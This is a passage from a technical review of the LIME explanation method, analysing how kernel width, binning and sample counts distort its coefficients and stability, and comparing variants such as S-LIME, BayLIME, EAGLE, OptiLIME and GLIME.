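which lies between the instance and the data mean. When this centre falls exactly in the middle of the instance's bin, the samples inside the bin have the same average value as those outside it. A linear model then has the same average output for both groups, and the coefficient is zero whatever the model's slope. For standard normal data, for example, the quartile bin just above the mean runs from 0 to 0.67. An instance at 0.43 loses its coefficient at ν = 0.53, because the weighted samples are then centred at 0.34, the middle of the bin.

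This exact failure does not occur in the default software. No kernel width there can remove a feature from the explanation of a linear model, although changing the number of bins can.

### The average slope without binning

When the user turns binning off, a coefficient no longer compares one bin with the rest. It is a slope, measured in standard deviations of the feature. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved what this slope converges to for a variant of LIME that samples from a normal distribution around the instance, gives every sample equal weight and has no penalty. Their proof uses Stein's lemma. For a normally distributed x with covariance matrix Σ, the lemma states that

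Σ⁻¹ cov(x, f(x)) = E[∇f(x)].

The left side is the set of least-squares coefficients, and the right side is the model's gradient (its slope in each direction), averaged over the samples. A linear surrogate fitted to normally distributed samples therefore gives the model's average slope.

Standard LIME without binning samples around the data mean and then applies weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. However, a normal density multiplied by a Gaussian kernel is proportional to another normal density. For a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the product is

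exp(−x²/2) · exp(−(x − ξ)²/(2ν²)) ∝ a normal density with mean ξ/(1 + ν²) and variance ν²/(1 + ν²).

With unlimited samples, the weighted regression gives the same coefficients as an unweighted regression on samples from this second distribution. Each coefficient is the model's average slope under that distribution.

For the model f(x) = x³ − x, the slope at any point is 3x² − 1, so at the instance x = 0 it is −1. The weighted variance of x is s² = ν²/(1 + ν²). This is also the weighted average of x², so the coefficient, which equals the average slope, is 3s² − 1. The table also gives R², which is (3s² − 1)²/(15s⁴ − 6s² + 1).

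| Setting | Kernel width | Coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0.1 | −0.97 | 1.00 |
| Narrow | 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| Default, one column | 0.75 | +0.08 | 0.01 |
| Default, 9 unused columns added | 2.37 | +1.55 | 0.36 |
| Default, 99 unused columns added | 7.5 | +1.95 | 0.40 |

The coefficient changes sign at a width of about 0.71, just below the default for one column. Every row uses the same model, and the unused columns affect only the default width. R² doesn't show whether the sign is right. It is 0.40 both at a width of 0.5, where the sign is right, and with 99 unused columns, where the coefficient is +1.95 instead of −1.

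*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) makes a similar objection to the default kernel width and argues that a width above 1 is too large to be truly local. The default already exceeds 1 with two features. On standardised columns, such a width makes the kernel wider than the spread of the data.

When the instance is not at the mean, LIME also averages around the wrong point. With ten columns at the default width, the average for an instance at x = 2 is centred at about 0.30. The cubic model's slope at x = 2 is 11, but LIME gives 1.82. It gives 1.55 for the instance at 0, where the true slope is −1, so the two instances get almost the same explanation despite their very different slopes.

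A wide kernel can also average over parts of the model that do not apply to the instance. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, studied models that switch from one formula to another. Suppose a model has six independent, standardised features and outputs 2x₂ when x₆ is zero or less and 5x₄ when x₆ is positive. For an instance with x₆ = −1, about 40% of the weight at the default width falls on samples with positive x₆. LIME's coefficients are therefore about 1.2 for x₂ and 2.0 for x₄, when the correct local values are 2 and 0. This ranks x₄ above x₂, even though the model does not use x₄ for this instance. Amoukou and Brunel ran LIME on a model of this type and found non-zero scores for a feature that the model ignored for the instances they examined. Correlations in the data could not have been the cause, because the features were independent.

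Turning off binning removes the bin edges at which the explanation can jump as the instance moves. Agarwal and colleagues proved that, in their variant without binning, the explanation changes by at most the distance moved multiplied by G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the samples. But this bound loosens as σ shrinks, so a more local explanation may also be more sensitive to small changes in the instance.

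### How much kernel width matters in experiments

Kopper tested kernel width with the R version of LIME and binning turned off. He trained a random forest on simulated data in which one feature had a wave-shaped effect and a second was pure noise. Near one instance, the forest's output had a slope of about −4.5. LIME recovered this slope at a width of 0.08, but at a width of 2 its average slope was +0.64. When Kopper explained a linear model, all but very small widths gave nearly the correct coefficients, as the theory predicts, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere.

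The results were less clear on real data. Kopper trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., and asked LIME for the three most influential features at widths from almost 0 to 20. For each width, he counted how often each feature appeared in repeated explanations. On one day, LIME consistently selected temperature, wind speed and the weather situation at widths between 0.5 and 1. On several others he found no such range. The explanations varied from run to run at small widths, and the widths large enough to make them stable also made them global.

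At large widths, temperature and humidity always appeared, with either wind speed or season in third place. Kopper also noticed that even the supposedly local explanations looked similar for many days. The shift towards the data mean in the cubic example would produce this pattern, although he did not test for it. Because the right answer was unknown, he could not tell whether LIME had missed local effects or there were few to find.

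In *s-LIME* (a different method from Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) also worked without binning when they explained a random forest trained on wine data. For one wine, every coefficient was zero at a kernel width of 0.1, and the ranking of features changed between widths of 0.75 and 100. They attributed the zeros to the kernel placing almost all the weight on the instance itself.

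A random forest can also produce zeros because its output is constant between the thresholds at which its trees split, so its exact slope is zero at almost every point. Gaudel and colleagues point out that a sufficiently local slope is mathematically correct but useless for such a model. The user therefore has to choose a scale over which to measure the effect.

Amoukou and Brunel measured how often kernel width changes the sign of an effect in the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and explained its predictions for the rest, first with the width set to the median distance between pairs of applicants and then with half that width. Between the two widths, 20% of the coefficients changed sign.

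This is a high rate for a change many users would consider minor, but it may overstate the effect of width. Coefficients close to zero can change sign by chance, and a model with 20 features may have many of them. Amoukou and Brunel did not report how many signs change when LIME runs twice at the same width.

### How the number of bins changes an effect

Default binning removes the effect of kernel width for additive models, but the bins themselves then determine the coefficients. For a linear model with coefficient λ_j on feature j, Garreau and von Luxburg show that

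β_j = λ_j × (mean of the feature in the instance's bin − average of its means in the other bins).

The exact value of the instance does not appear in this formula, only its bin. Suppose a feature is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 and the instance has the value 1. The bins then have equal widths, and the coefficient depends on how many there are:

| Number of bins | Instance's bin | Mean in that bin | Average of the other means | Reported ÷ true coefficient |
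|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 10 | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| 3 | −3.3 to 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (default) | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1 | −0.11 | 1.11 |

With three or five bins, the instance falls in the middle bin, where the feature's average value is the same as in the other bins combined. So the feature's coefficient is zero, even if that feature has the largest effect in the model. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a ten-feature linear model, using 5,000 samples and 100 repeated runs. Changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

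The sign of the reported effect can also depend on the bin. With four bins, the reported effect is 3.33 times the true coefficient for an instance at 1 and −3.33 times for an instance at −1, even though the model responds to the feature in the same way at both points. In a loan explanation, income would appear to help an applicant with above-average income and hurt one with below-average income.

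Neither result is an error if the user reads the coefficient as a comparison between bins. Applicants with middling incomes may well have the same average score as all other applicants combined. But a user who sees a coefficient of zero will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores income.

Using more bins makes the comparison more precise but does not turn it into a slope. As the bins become very narrow, the coefficient approaches λ_j times the distance between the instance and the feature's mean. For linear models, Kernel SHAP, another explanation method that divides a prediction among the features relative to an average, gives the same value. The ratio in the table approaches 1 only because the instance is one unit from the mean. For an instance eight units away, it would approach 8.

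Bins can also create effects where the model is flat. For example, suppose a model has two features with four bins each, and outputs 1 when both features fall in a particular pair of bins and 0 otherwise. At the default width, an instance inside that pair gets a coefficient of 0.34 for each feature. An instance that shares only the first feature's bin still gets 0.22 for that feature, even if its second feature is several bins away and the model outputs 0 all around it. This happens because the kernel counts mismatched bins regardless of how far apart they are. Garreau and von Luxburg found this effect with a decision tree and call it undesirable, though they expect it to be less visible with many features, because an instance is then less likely to line up with such a region.

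### R² can miss these changes

Users often have only the R² of an explanation with which to check it. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) tested whether R² changes when a feature is represented differently. He trained a random forest on the Adult dataset and kept it fixed. He divided age into three, five or ten bins, of either equal width or equal frequency, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the model. With three equal-width bins, the model received an age of about 29 for everyone under 41. Patel turned off LIME's own binning so that it would not interfere, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people five times in each condition.

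He compared the change in the age coefficient with the change from rerunning LIME with a different random seed. The coefficient moved 3.2 times as much as it did between reruns with three equal-width bins, and 1.15 times as much with three equal-frequency bins. In the other four conditions, the change was no larger than the rerun noise. The median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, even the two where the coefficient moved by more than the noise.

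Age is only one of 12 features in this model, so a real change in its effect might barely alter the surrogate's overall fit. The study also covers only one dataset and one type of model. But a user who relied on R² would have seen no difference between the explanation that used exact ages and the one that treated everyone under 41 as 29.

Patel also ran LIME with its default binning, which raised the median R² for the original data from 0.545 to 0.623. The binned version's coefficients compare bins, while the unbinned version's are slopes, so a user can't tell from the higher R² which explanation better answers their question.

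## Why repeated runs disagree and how to steady them

When only the random seed changes, each LIME coefficient varies around a fixed long-run value, and this variation need not grow with the number of features. The list of top features still becomes less reliable as features are added, because noise can rank each additional feature above one with a real effect.

### How far one coefficient moves between runs

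The black-box model returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. The noise comes from the part of its output that the linear surrogate can't reproduce, such as interactions or movement within a bin. Let s be the standard deviation of this leftover part. At the default kernel width the weights are almost equal, and the standard error of a coefficient (its typical distance from the long-run value) is then about

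s / √(3n/16),

where n is the number of samples. The 3/16 is the variance of a yes/no feature that equals 1 a quarter of the time, as it does with quartile bins. With the default 5,000 samples, the standard error is s/31. If the surrogate typically misses the loan model's approval probability by 0.2, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.0065.

The number of features, d, does not appear in the formula. LIME draws the features independently, so adding one does not make another's weight harder to estimate, as long as the samples far outnumber the features. The leftover spread s may change with d, but for a probability it can't exceed 0.5, which limits the standard error to about 0.016.

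### Why the ranking still gets worse

Suppose the model ignores most of its features. Their true coefficients are zero, but their estimates scatter around zero, and the largest estimate grows with the number of ignored features. LIME ranks features by the absolute size of their estimates, so a large negative estimate ranks as high as an equally large positive one. The last column below gives the chance that a feature with a true effect of three standard errors outranks every ignored feature.

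| Ignored features | Largest estimate, in standard errors | Largest by absolute size | Real effect ranks above all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 84% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 34% |

In the loan example, an effect of three standard errors is 0.02, or two percentage points of approval probability. If stronger features fill all but the last place on the list, a feature with this effect takes the last place in most runs when there are 10 features the model doesn't use, but in only about a third of runs when there are 1,000. In the other runs, one of the unused features takes that place.

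Drawing more samples solves this problem and takes fairly little compute. With 20,000 samples instead of 5,000, the same effect is six standard errors and outranks all 1,000 ignored features about 99% of the time. But when two features have equal true coefficients, their order can vary between runs however many samples are drawn.

**Uneven weights increase the noise.** With 50 features and a kernel width of 1, 5,000 samples have an effective sample size of only about 292. Even without the ridge penalty, the standard error for the same s rises from s/31 to roughly s/8.

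**Lasso selection adds its own noise.** Zhou and colleagues showed this with an exactly linear model, y = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, and 1,000 random samples. Ordinary least squares would recover all three coefficients exactly in every run. The lasso instead adds features one at a time, choosing whichever correlates best with the output not yet explained. When it chooses between x₂ and x₃, that output still includes the effects of both, and chance correlations in the sample can make x₃ look stronger. In about 20% of runs, x₃ entered before x₂. The package's default selection for six or fewer features also adds them one at a time, so it probably has a similar weakness.

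### The 2016 claim and the evidence

Uneven kernel weights usually make LIME less robust to sampling noise, because the effective sample size is largest when all weights are equal. Ribeiro and colleagues attributed LIME's robustness to these weights, but weighting can reduce noise only if the surrogate fits much better near the instance, which would make s smaller.

In another test on the breast-cancer data, Zhou and colleagues explained one prediction 100 times with 1,000 samples per run. Only three of the 30 features appeared consistently in the top five, and their order changed between runs. In their 20-run comparison, the top-five Jaccard index was 0.59. Sharing four of the five features would give 0.67, so pairs of runs shared fewer than four on average.

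That case was worse than most. The top-five index averaged 0.80 across 50 randomly chosen cases from the same dataset. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports cases with almost no disagreement. For one newsgroup message, LIME chose the same three words in all 100 runs. Its explanations also varied little for a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a score of criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. This fits the calculation above, since runs agree when the gaps between coefficients are large compared with their standard errors.

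### How many samples guarantee a stable answer

The worst-case guarantee that Garreau and von Luxburg proved also depends on the number of features. Let C be the largest absolute output of the model. As before, p is the number of bins and c is the average weight factor per feature. The whole set of coefficients, including the intercept, lies within a total distance ε of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − η if n is at least the larger of

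2¹² C d⁴ p⁴ e^(1/ν²) log(8d/η) / (c^(2d) ε²)

and

2¹⁵ C² d⁷ p⁸ e^(2/ν²) log(8d/η) / (c^(4d) ε²).

For a probability model with quartile bins, the default kernel width, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the second expression is about 3 × 10²⁰ samples for 10 features and 3 × 10²⁷ for 100. At this width, c^(4d) stays close to 0.07, so nearly all of the growth comes from d⁷.

These numbers are only upper bounds. Under the standard-error formula, 5,000 samples already give a typical total error of about 0.05 with 10 features, even if s is 0.5. With 100 features, about 14,000 samples give a typical total error of 0.1. The total error grows with √d because it combines the errors of all the coefficients, even though adding features doesn't make each coefficient less accurate. The theorem proves that LIME converges, but users can't rely on it to choose how many samples to draw.

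### Two indices of stability

Visani and colleagues proposed measuring stability by running LIME several times and comparing every pair of runs. They use two indices, both from 0 to 100, because runs can select the same features but give them different coefficients.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs choose the same features. It is the average percentage of chosen features that two runs share. If every pair of seven-feature explanations has six features in common, the VSI is 86. Choosing seven features at random would give an average VSI of 35 with 20 features but only 7 with 100, so the same score is further above chance when there are more features.

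The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether the runs give a feature similar coefficients:

1. For each run that includes the feature, compute a 95% confidence interval, which is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
2. Find the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap.
3. Average this share over the features.

CSI can be high even when the coefficients are imprecise. The intervals from two runs stop overlapping only when the estimates are at least 3.92 standard errors apart, but the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of only 1.41 standard errors. With equal weights, about 99.4% of pairs should therefore overlap whether each run uses 500 samples or 50,000, because noisier estimates have wider intervals. This matches the scores just above 99 that Barrera-Vicent and colleagues measured with nearly equal weights.

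The CSI is better at detecting uneven weights. Its interval formula treats a sample's weight as a measure of precision and in effect counts all n samples, even when a few carry most of the weight. The intervals are then too narrow by a factor of roughly √(n/n_eff), where n_eff is the effective sample size. This can explain the very low score that Barrera-Vicent and colleagues got with a mismatched kernel width.

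Visani and colleagues used ten runs, which at the default settings means 50,000 model queries for each explanation checked. For their credit model with 20 variables, computing both indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. The same check would take much longer with a slow model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network, compared with under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees.

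### S-LIME: sampling until the choice is clear

Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to decide how many samples an explanation needs. It starts with, say, 1,000 samples and runs the lasso. Whenever the lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be their correlations with the unexplained output, and let V/n be the estimated variance of the difference between them. S-LIME accepts the leader if

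ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α √(2V/n),

where Z_α is the cutoff for the chosen confidence level, 1.645 for 95%. The factor of 2 is there because the question is whether a fresh run would choose the same feature, and both runs contain noise. If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many samples would probably pass it,

n′ = n (Z_α / Z)²,

where Z is the observed difference divided by √(2V/n). It then starts again with n′ samples. For example, a Z of 0.82 with 1,000 samples calls for about 4,000. A cap stops the process when two features are too close to separate, and S-LIME then makes one last run at the cap without testing.

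Zhou and colleagues compared 20 runs of each method on 50 cases from two datasets. The second dataset concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and has 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 time points). The table shows the average Jaccard index.

| Features compared | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
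| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME was much less stable on the sepsis data, as expected from the ranking calculation, although the model was also different (a recurrent neural network instead of a random forest). S-LIME improved stability by a large margin, but it could use up to 10,000 samples for the cancer data and 100,000 for sepsis, while LIME always used 1,000. Zhou and colleagues did not run plain LIME with the larger numbers. It would probably have done about as well, because S-LIME changes neither the sampler nor the regression. The advantage of S-LIME is that it can stop early when the choice is easy.

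Even 100,000 samples were not always enough. For a support vector machine trained on the cancer data, the top-five index rose from 0.18 to only 0.67.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a formula whose slopes are known, f(x) = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.05)² + 5.2x₄ + 5x₅, at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). S-LIME scored 1.0 at every position, meaning its runs agreed perfectly. The researchers expected x₁ to rank above x₂, but the slopes at this point are about 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂, so x₂ should rank above x₁. They reported only agreement between runs, so the results do not show which order S-LIME chose.

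### BayLIME: adding prior knowledge

Taking more samples is impractical when each query is slow. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image explanation that must be ready within 20 seconds, which left time for only about 100 samples. Three runs of LIME with that many samples gave noticeably different results.

BayLIME combines the samples with a prior, which is an estimate of the coefficients made beforehand. For a single feature, the result is a weighted average:

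β = (k · β_prior + S · β_data) / (k + S).

Here S is the information in the weighted samples, which also determines how strongly ridge regression shrinks the coefficients, and k is how much the prior is trusted. Ordinary ridge regression is this formula with a prior of zero, so standard LIME already uses it with k = 1.

The prior is the same in every run, so the variation between runs shrinks by a factor of S/(k + S). Zhao and colleagues tried k = 20 and k = 200. At LIME's default tabular settings, S is about 490 with 5,000 samples and 10 with 100 samples, which gives these reductions:

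| Samples | k = 20 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4% | 29% |
| 100 | 67% | 95% |

A prior is therefore most useful when samples are scarce, but it also largely determines the explanation then. Zhao and colleagues explained each prediction 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. LIME's rankings agreed very little when it used fewer than about 200 samples. BayLIME did no better without prior knowledge, but improved with a prior. In some settings, agreement first fell as they added samples, because the noisy data began to influence the rankings alongside the fixed prior.

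The prior in these tests came from LIME explanations of similar instances, which also require queries. Averaging 20 such explanations at 5,000 samples each would take 100,000 queries, though later explanations could reuse the resulting prior.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but they also found that an imperfect prior can still help. In one test, they explained image models containing a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes the model give a wrong answer. The trigger was the correct explanation, so they scored each explanation by the area it shared with the trigger, divided by the total area the two covered. For one type of backdoor, LIME alone scored 0.385, the prior alone scored 0 because it highlighted a spot near the trigger but not the trigger itself, and the two together scored 0.406. For the other type,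 LIME scored 0.599, the prior 0.150 and the combination 0.637. These small gains are in accuracy, not just in agreement between runs.

### Choosing the samples

Another way to save queries is to choose samples that give more information about the coefficients. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) does this using the statistical theory of experimental design. For a given kernel width, it searches for a few sampling points that together minimise the uncertainty of the coefficients, as measured by the D-criterion. It then places most samples at these points, with a little random noise because querying the same point twice would return the same output, and adds the instance itself.

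They tested it on a curve with a single feature, using 10 samples per explanation and 100 runs at each of 11 points. The surrogate's weighted error was lower than LIME's at 10 points, by anywhere from almost nothing to 21%. At the last point, on the edge of the range, it was 35% higher. The method saves fewer queries than it appears to, because they first chose a kernel width for each point by running LIME repeatedly, which they admit would be impractical for a model that takes a lot of compute to run.

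This is weak evidence for high-dimensional data. Stadler and colleagues used no binning or feature selection, and they searched a grid of 201 positions, which would grow to 201¹⁰ for 10 features. Default binning may also leave little to gain. The most informative equally weighted design sets each yes/no feature to 1 in half of the samples instead of a quarter, which reduces the number of queries needed by only about 25% if the residual variance stays the same.

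Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose samples in small batches instead. Their method, EAGLE, works as follows:

1. Query the model on 10 random samples and fit a linear surrogate that also estimates its own uncertainty.
2. Generate 1,000 candidate samples without querying the model.
3. Score each candidate z by w(z) · zᵀVz, where w is its kernel weight and V describes the uncertainty that remains about the coefficients.
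4. Query the model on the 10 candidates with the highest scores and refit the surrogate.
5. Repeat until the total reaches 500 queries.

The score favours samples that are close to the instance and informative about coefficients that are still uncertain. V depends on which samples EAGLE has already chosen and on their weights, but not on the model's predictions. EAGLE could therefore choose all 500 samples before querying the model, which makes it a step-by-step version of experimental design.

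Chugh and colleagues measured agreement on the top five features for 50 instances from each of six datasets:

| Dataset | LIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (criminal risk) | 0.772 | 0.802 |
| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.775 |
| Adult (income) | 0.669 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope signals) | 0.647 | 0.785 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.733 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.704 | 0.825 |

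EAGLE was more stable than LIME on every dataset, though only slightly on COMPAS. Part of the gain may come from EAGLE's stronger prior, since consistency in the tests rose with the strength of the prior up to a point. BayesLIME also selects samples by their uncertainty, but EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500, and only 60 to 240 to match its consistency.

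Choosing the samples takes time. With 500 queries on COMPAS, EAGLE took 8.16 seconds per explanation and LIME took 0.113. If LIME's running time kept growing with the number of samples at the measured rate, LIME could make about 40,000 queries in those 8.16 seconds, which would cut its standard errors to about a ninth. EAGLE makes sense for slow or expensive models, but for a fast random forest it would be better to draw more samples with LIME.

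### Steady explanations of the wrong thing

None of these methods corrects the systematic errors caused by the kernel width and the sampler. S-LIME converges to the same coefficients as plain LIME, and so does BayLIME as its samples come to outweigh the prior. Visani and colleagues warn that explanations that agree with each other can still approximate the model poorly.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues built data with eight features and six regions, with three known features determining the answer in each region. At one point in each region, they ran LIME 100 times on a random forest's prediction. In three of the regions, LIME mostly selected the features that divided the data into regions instead of those that mattered locally. Using more samples would have made LIME select those features more consistently, but would not have corrected the error.

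When the model is not linear, experimental design can change the long-run answer because the surrogate is fitted to a different set of points. The new answer is not necessarily better. For example, the model f(x) = x³ − x has a slope of −1 at 0. If half the samples are at −1.2 and half at 1.2, every run gives a fitted slope of 1.2² − 1 = +0.44, which has the wrong sign.

The same caution applies to methods that change the sampling distribution or the surrogate. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene explained network-attack classifiers with 32 features. They report that drawing perturbations from Beta or Pareto distributions often made repeated explanations more consistent, and that decision-tree surrogates could reach an R² of almost 1. But a different distribution samples a different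 part of the model's behaviour, so better agreement and fit on those samples do not show that the explanation is more accurate near the instance.

Fixing the random seed hides the variation without reducing it. Averaging ten runs with different seeds takes 50,000 queries at the default settings but cuts the standard errors to about a third. The spread between the runs also shows which feature rankings are due to chance.

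## Choosing the kernel width or sampling closer to the instance

Drawing more samples makes LIME's explanations more stable, but if the kernel is too wide, they still reflect the model's behavior far from the instance. One fix is to keep LIME's sampler and search for a better kernel width. Another is to draw the samples close to the instance, which makes the kernel mostly or entirely unnecessary.

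In 2020, Zhao and colleagues wrote that there was no effective way to find the best kernel settings. The best available strategy was to try several and see whether the explanations made sense, but they warned that this was open to error and bias. A user who works this way may stop at the first explanation that looks right.

### Searching for a width

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, replaced this trial and error with an automatic search for tabular LIME without binning. They expect a wider kernel to lower R², because a straight line fits a curve less well over a longer stretch, and to raise stability, because a slope is easier to estimate from points that are far apart. The user therefore sets the lowest acceptable R², and the search looks for the largest width that still reaches it.

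If T is the requested R², the search maximises

score(ν) = R²(ν) if R²(ν) ≤ T, and 2T − R²(ν) otherwise.

The score is highest where R² equals T. With T = 0.9, widths that give an R² of 0.85 or 0.95 both score 0.85. R² varies from run to run, so OptiLIME uses Bayesian optimisation, which tries some widths at random and then uses the results to choose the next ones. OptiLIME's kernel divides the squared distance by the width, so a width in its notation corresponds to 2ν².

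Visani and colleagues first tested the idea on a curve with a single feature. As the kernel widened, R² fell and the coefficient stability index (CSI) rose, apart from some noise. The pattern held at every point they explained. This supports the trade-off in one dimension, but they did not repeat the test with many features.

Their second example was a gradient boosting model, trained on a US health survey of 14,407 people, that predicts the risk of death over 20 years from 79 features. They explained the predictions for two people chosen at random, with T set to 0.9. One more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower kernel to reach the same R² and was less stable. The differences are plausible, but nobody knows the correct local effects for this model.

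Each search took about two minutes on a laptop and tried around 40 widths. At 5,000 fresh samples per width, that would be 200,000 model queries. Most of these queries are avoidable because LIME draws its samples the same way at every width, so a search could query the model on one set of samples and then recompute only the weights.

The search also depends on turning off the ridge penalty. Visani and colleagues argue that ridge regression is meant for noisy data, while LIME's samples have no noise because each output comes directly from the model. That is only partly right, since the part of the output that the linear surrogate can't fit still makes the coefficients vary between runs. But the penalty does distort narrow fits. R² can then be low at small widths as well as large ones, so the relationship that the search relies on no longer holds. Gaudel and colleagues, who left the penalty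 on, described the result as a paradox in which higher locality gives poor explanations.

### What a high R² can hide

R² measures the fit over LIME's own weighted samples, and it can be high when an important coefficient is wrong. Suppose a model has two independent, standardised features and computes

f(x) = 10x₁ + x₂³ − x₂.

At the instance (0, 0), the slope for x₂ is −1. With a very wide kernel, LIME gives +2, but R² is still 0.945 because x₁ accounts for most of the variation. R² is at least this high at every width, so a minimum of 0.9 excludes no widths, and OptiLIME would favour the widest kernel in its search range. With many features this problem is probably common, because one poorly described feature barely affects the overall R².

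R² need not fall steadily as the kernel widens, either. For the earlier example x³ − x, it drops almost to zero and then rises again, so a requested R² of 0.39 matches widths of both 0.50 and 4.9. OptiLIME is designed to prefer the larger width, which gives the coefficient the wrong sign. A higher minimum R² avoids this. At 0.9, the only matching width is about 0.33, and the coefficient is −0.71.

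**A narrow kernel can also produce a high R² by overfitting.** A regression with d features and n equally weighted samples has an R² of about d/(n − 1) when the outputs are pure noise. The health survey has 79 standardised features, and for a person who is average on all of them, a width of 1.5 would leave only about 100 effective samples out of 5,000. A surrogate using all 79 features could then reach an R² of about 0.8 by chance. Selecting a few features reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it, because the selection favours features that happen to fit the same samples.

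Despite these problems, R² remains a common check. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), on energy systems, averages LIME's R² over the test cases and takes a high value to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. It would be better to draw fresh samples near the instance and compare LIME's linear model with the original model there.

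### Moving the kernel into the sampler

*GLIME* removes the weights by changing how often each sample appears. Suppose near and far samples are equally common, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Drawing near samples 90% of the time and far ones 10% of the time, all with weight 1, gives the same average loss up to a constant factor.

In general, let P be LIME's sampling distribution, w the kernel weight and Z the average weight under P. Define a new distribution Q = wP/Z. Then

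E_P[w · loss] + λ‖β‖² = Z · E_Q[loss] + λ‖β‖².

Dividing by Z does not change which coefficients minimise the expression, so LIME's objective is equivalent to

E_Q[loss] + (λ/Z)‖β‖².

GLIME-Binomial applies this step to LIME's image sampler. LIME shows each region with probability 1/2. If each hidden region multiplies the weight by a, GLIME-Binomial shows each region with probability 1/(1 + a). The regions remain independent because the kernel is a product of one factor per region.

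The same step works for tables with quartile bins. The sampler would draw the instance's own bin with probability 1/(1 + 3a) and otherwise choose among the other three bins with equal probability. That probability equals the share of matches under the old weighting. With 50 features and ν = 1, all 5,000 samples would have equal weight, which raises the effective sample size from 292 to 5,000. The explanation would be no more local than before, since the average sample would still match the instance in only 35% of its features.

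To keep LIME's objective exactly, the ridge penalty has to grow from λ to λ/Z, which would shrink the coefficients as much as before. GLIME's experiments use the usual penalty of 1, so part of their improvement comes from a penalty that is weaker relative to the data. LIME and GLIME-Binomial still converge to the same coefficients, because the penalty's influence disappears as the number of samples grows.

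### How much faster it converges

*GLIME* gives a number of samples sufficient to bring each method within a distance ε of its long-run explanation with probability 1 − δ. Up to a constant, these are

LIME: d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε²

GLIME-Binomial: d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε²

Here d is the number of regions and σ is the width in GLIME's notation, where a = exp(−1/σ²). The appendix proves a smaller bound for LIME, which replaces the first three factors with d⁵ · 2^(4d) · e^(4/σ²). Even so, the two bounds differ by a factor of 2^(4d), which is about 10²⁴ for 20 regions.

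Both formulas give a sufficient number of samples, not the minimum number, so that factor does not measure the real difference. With a very wide kernel, the two methods draw almost the same samples with almost the same weights, yet the bounds still differ by a factor of 2^(4d).

Effective sample size gives a more realistic comparison. The table shows it as a share of LIME's samples for a picture with 20 regions and Euclidean distance, along with the probability that GLIME-Binomial hides a given region. The last two columns give the Jaccard index for the top 20 regions in GLIME's tests with 1,024 samples. GLIME-Gauss is a variant that adds noise to the instance instead of hiding regions.

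| σ | LIME's effective share | Chance of hiding a region | Jaccard, GLIME-Binomial | Jaccard, GLIME-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001% | 1 in 9 million | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002% | 1.8% | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 2% | 27% | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 99% | 49% | 0.661 | 0.910 |

At narrow kernel widths, the gain grows exponentially with the number of regions, but at σ = 5 it almost vanishes. The gain is also small with the LIME library's default cosine distance, because the weights are already nearly equal.

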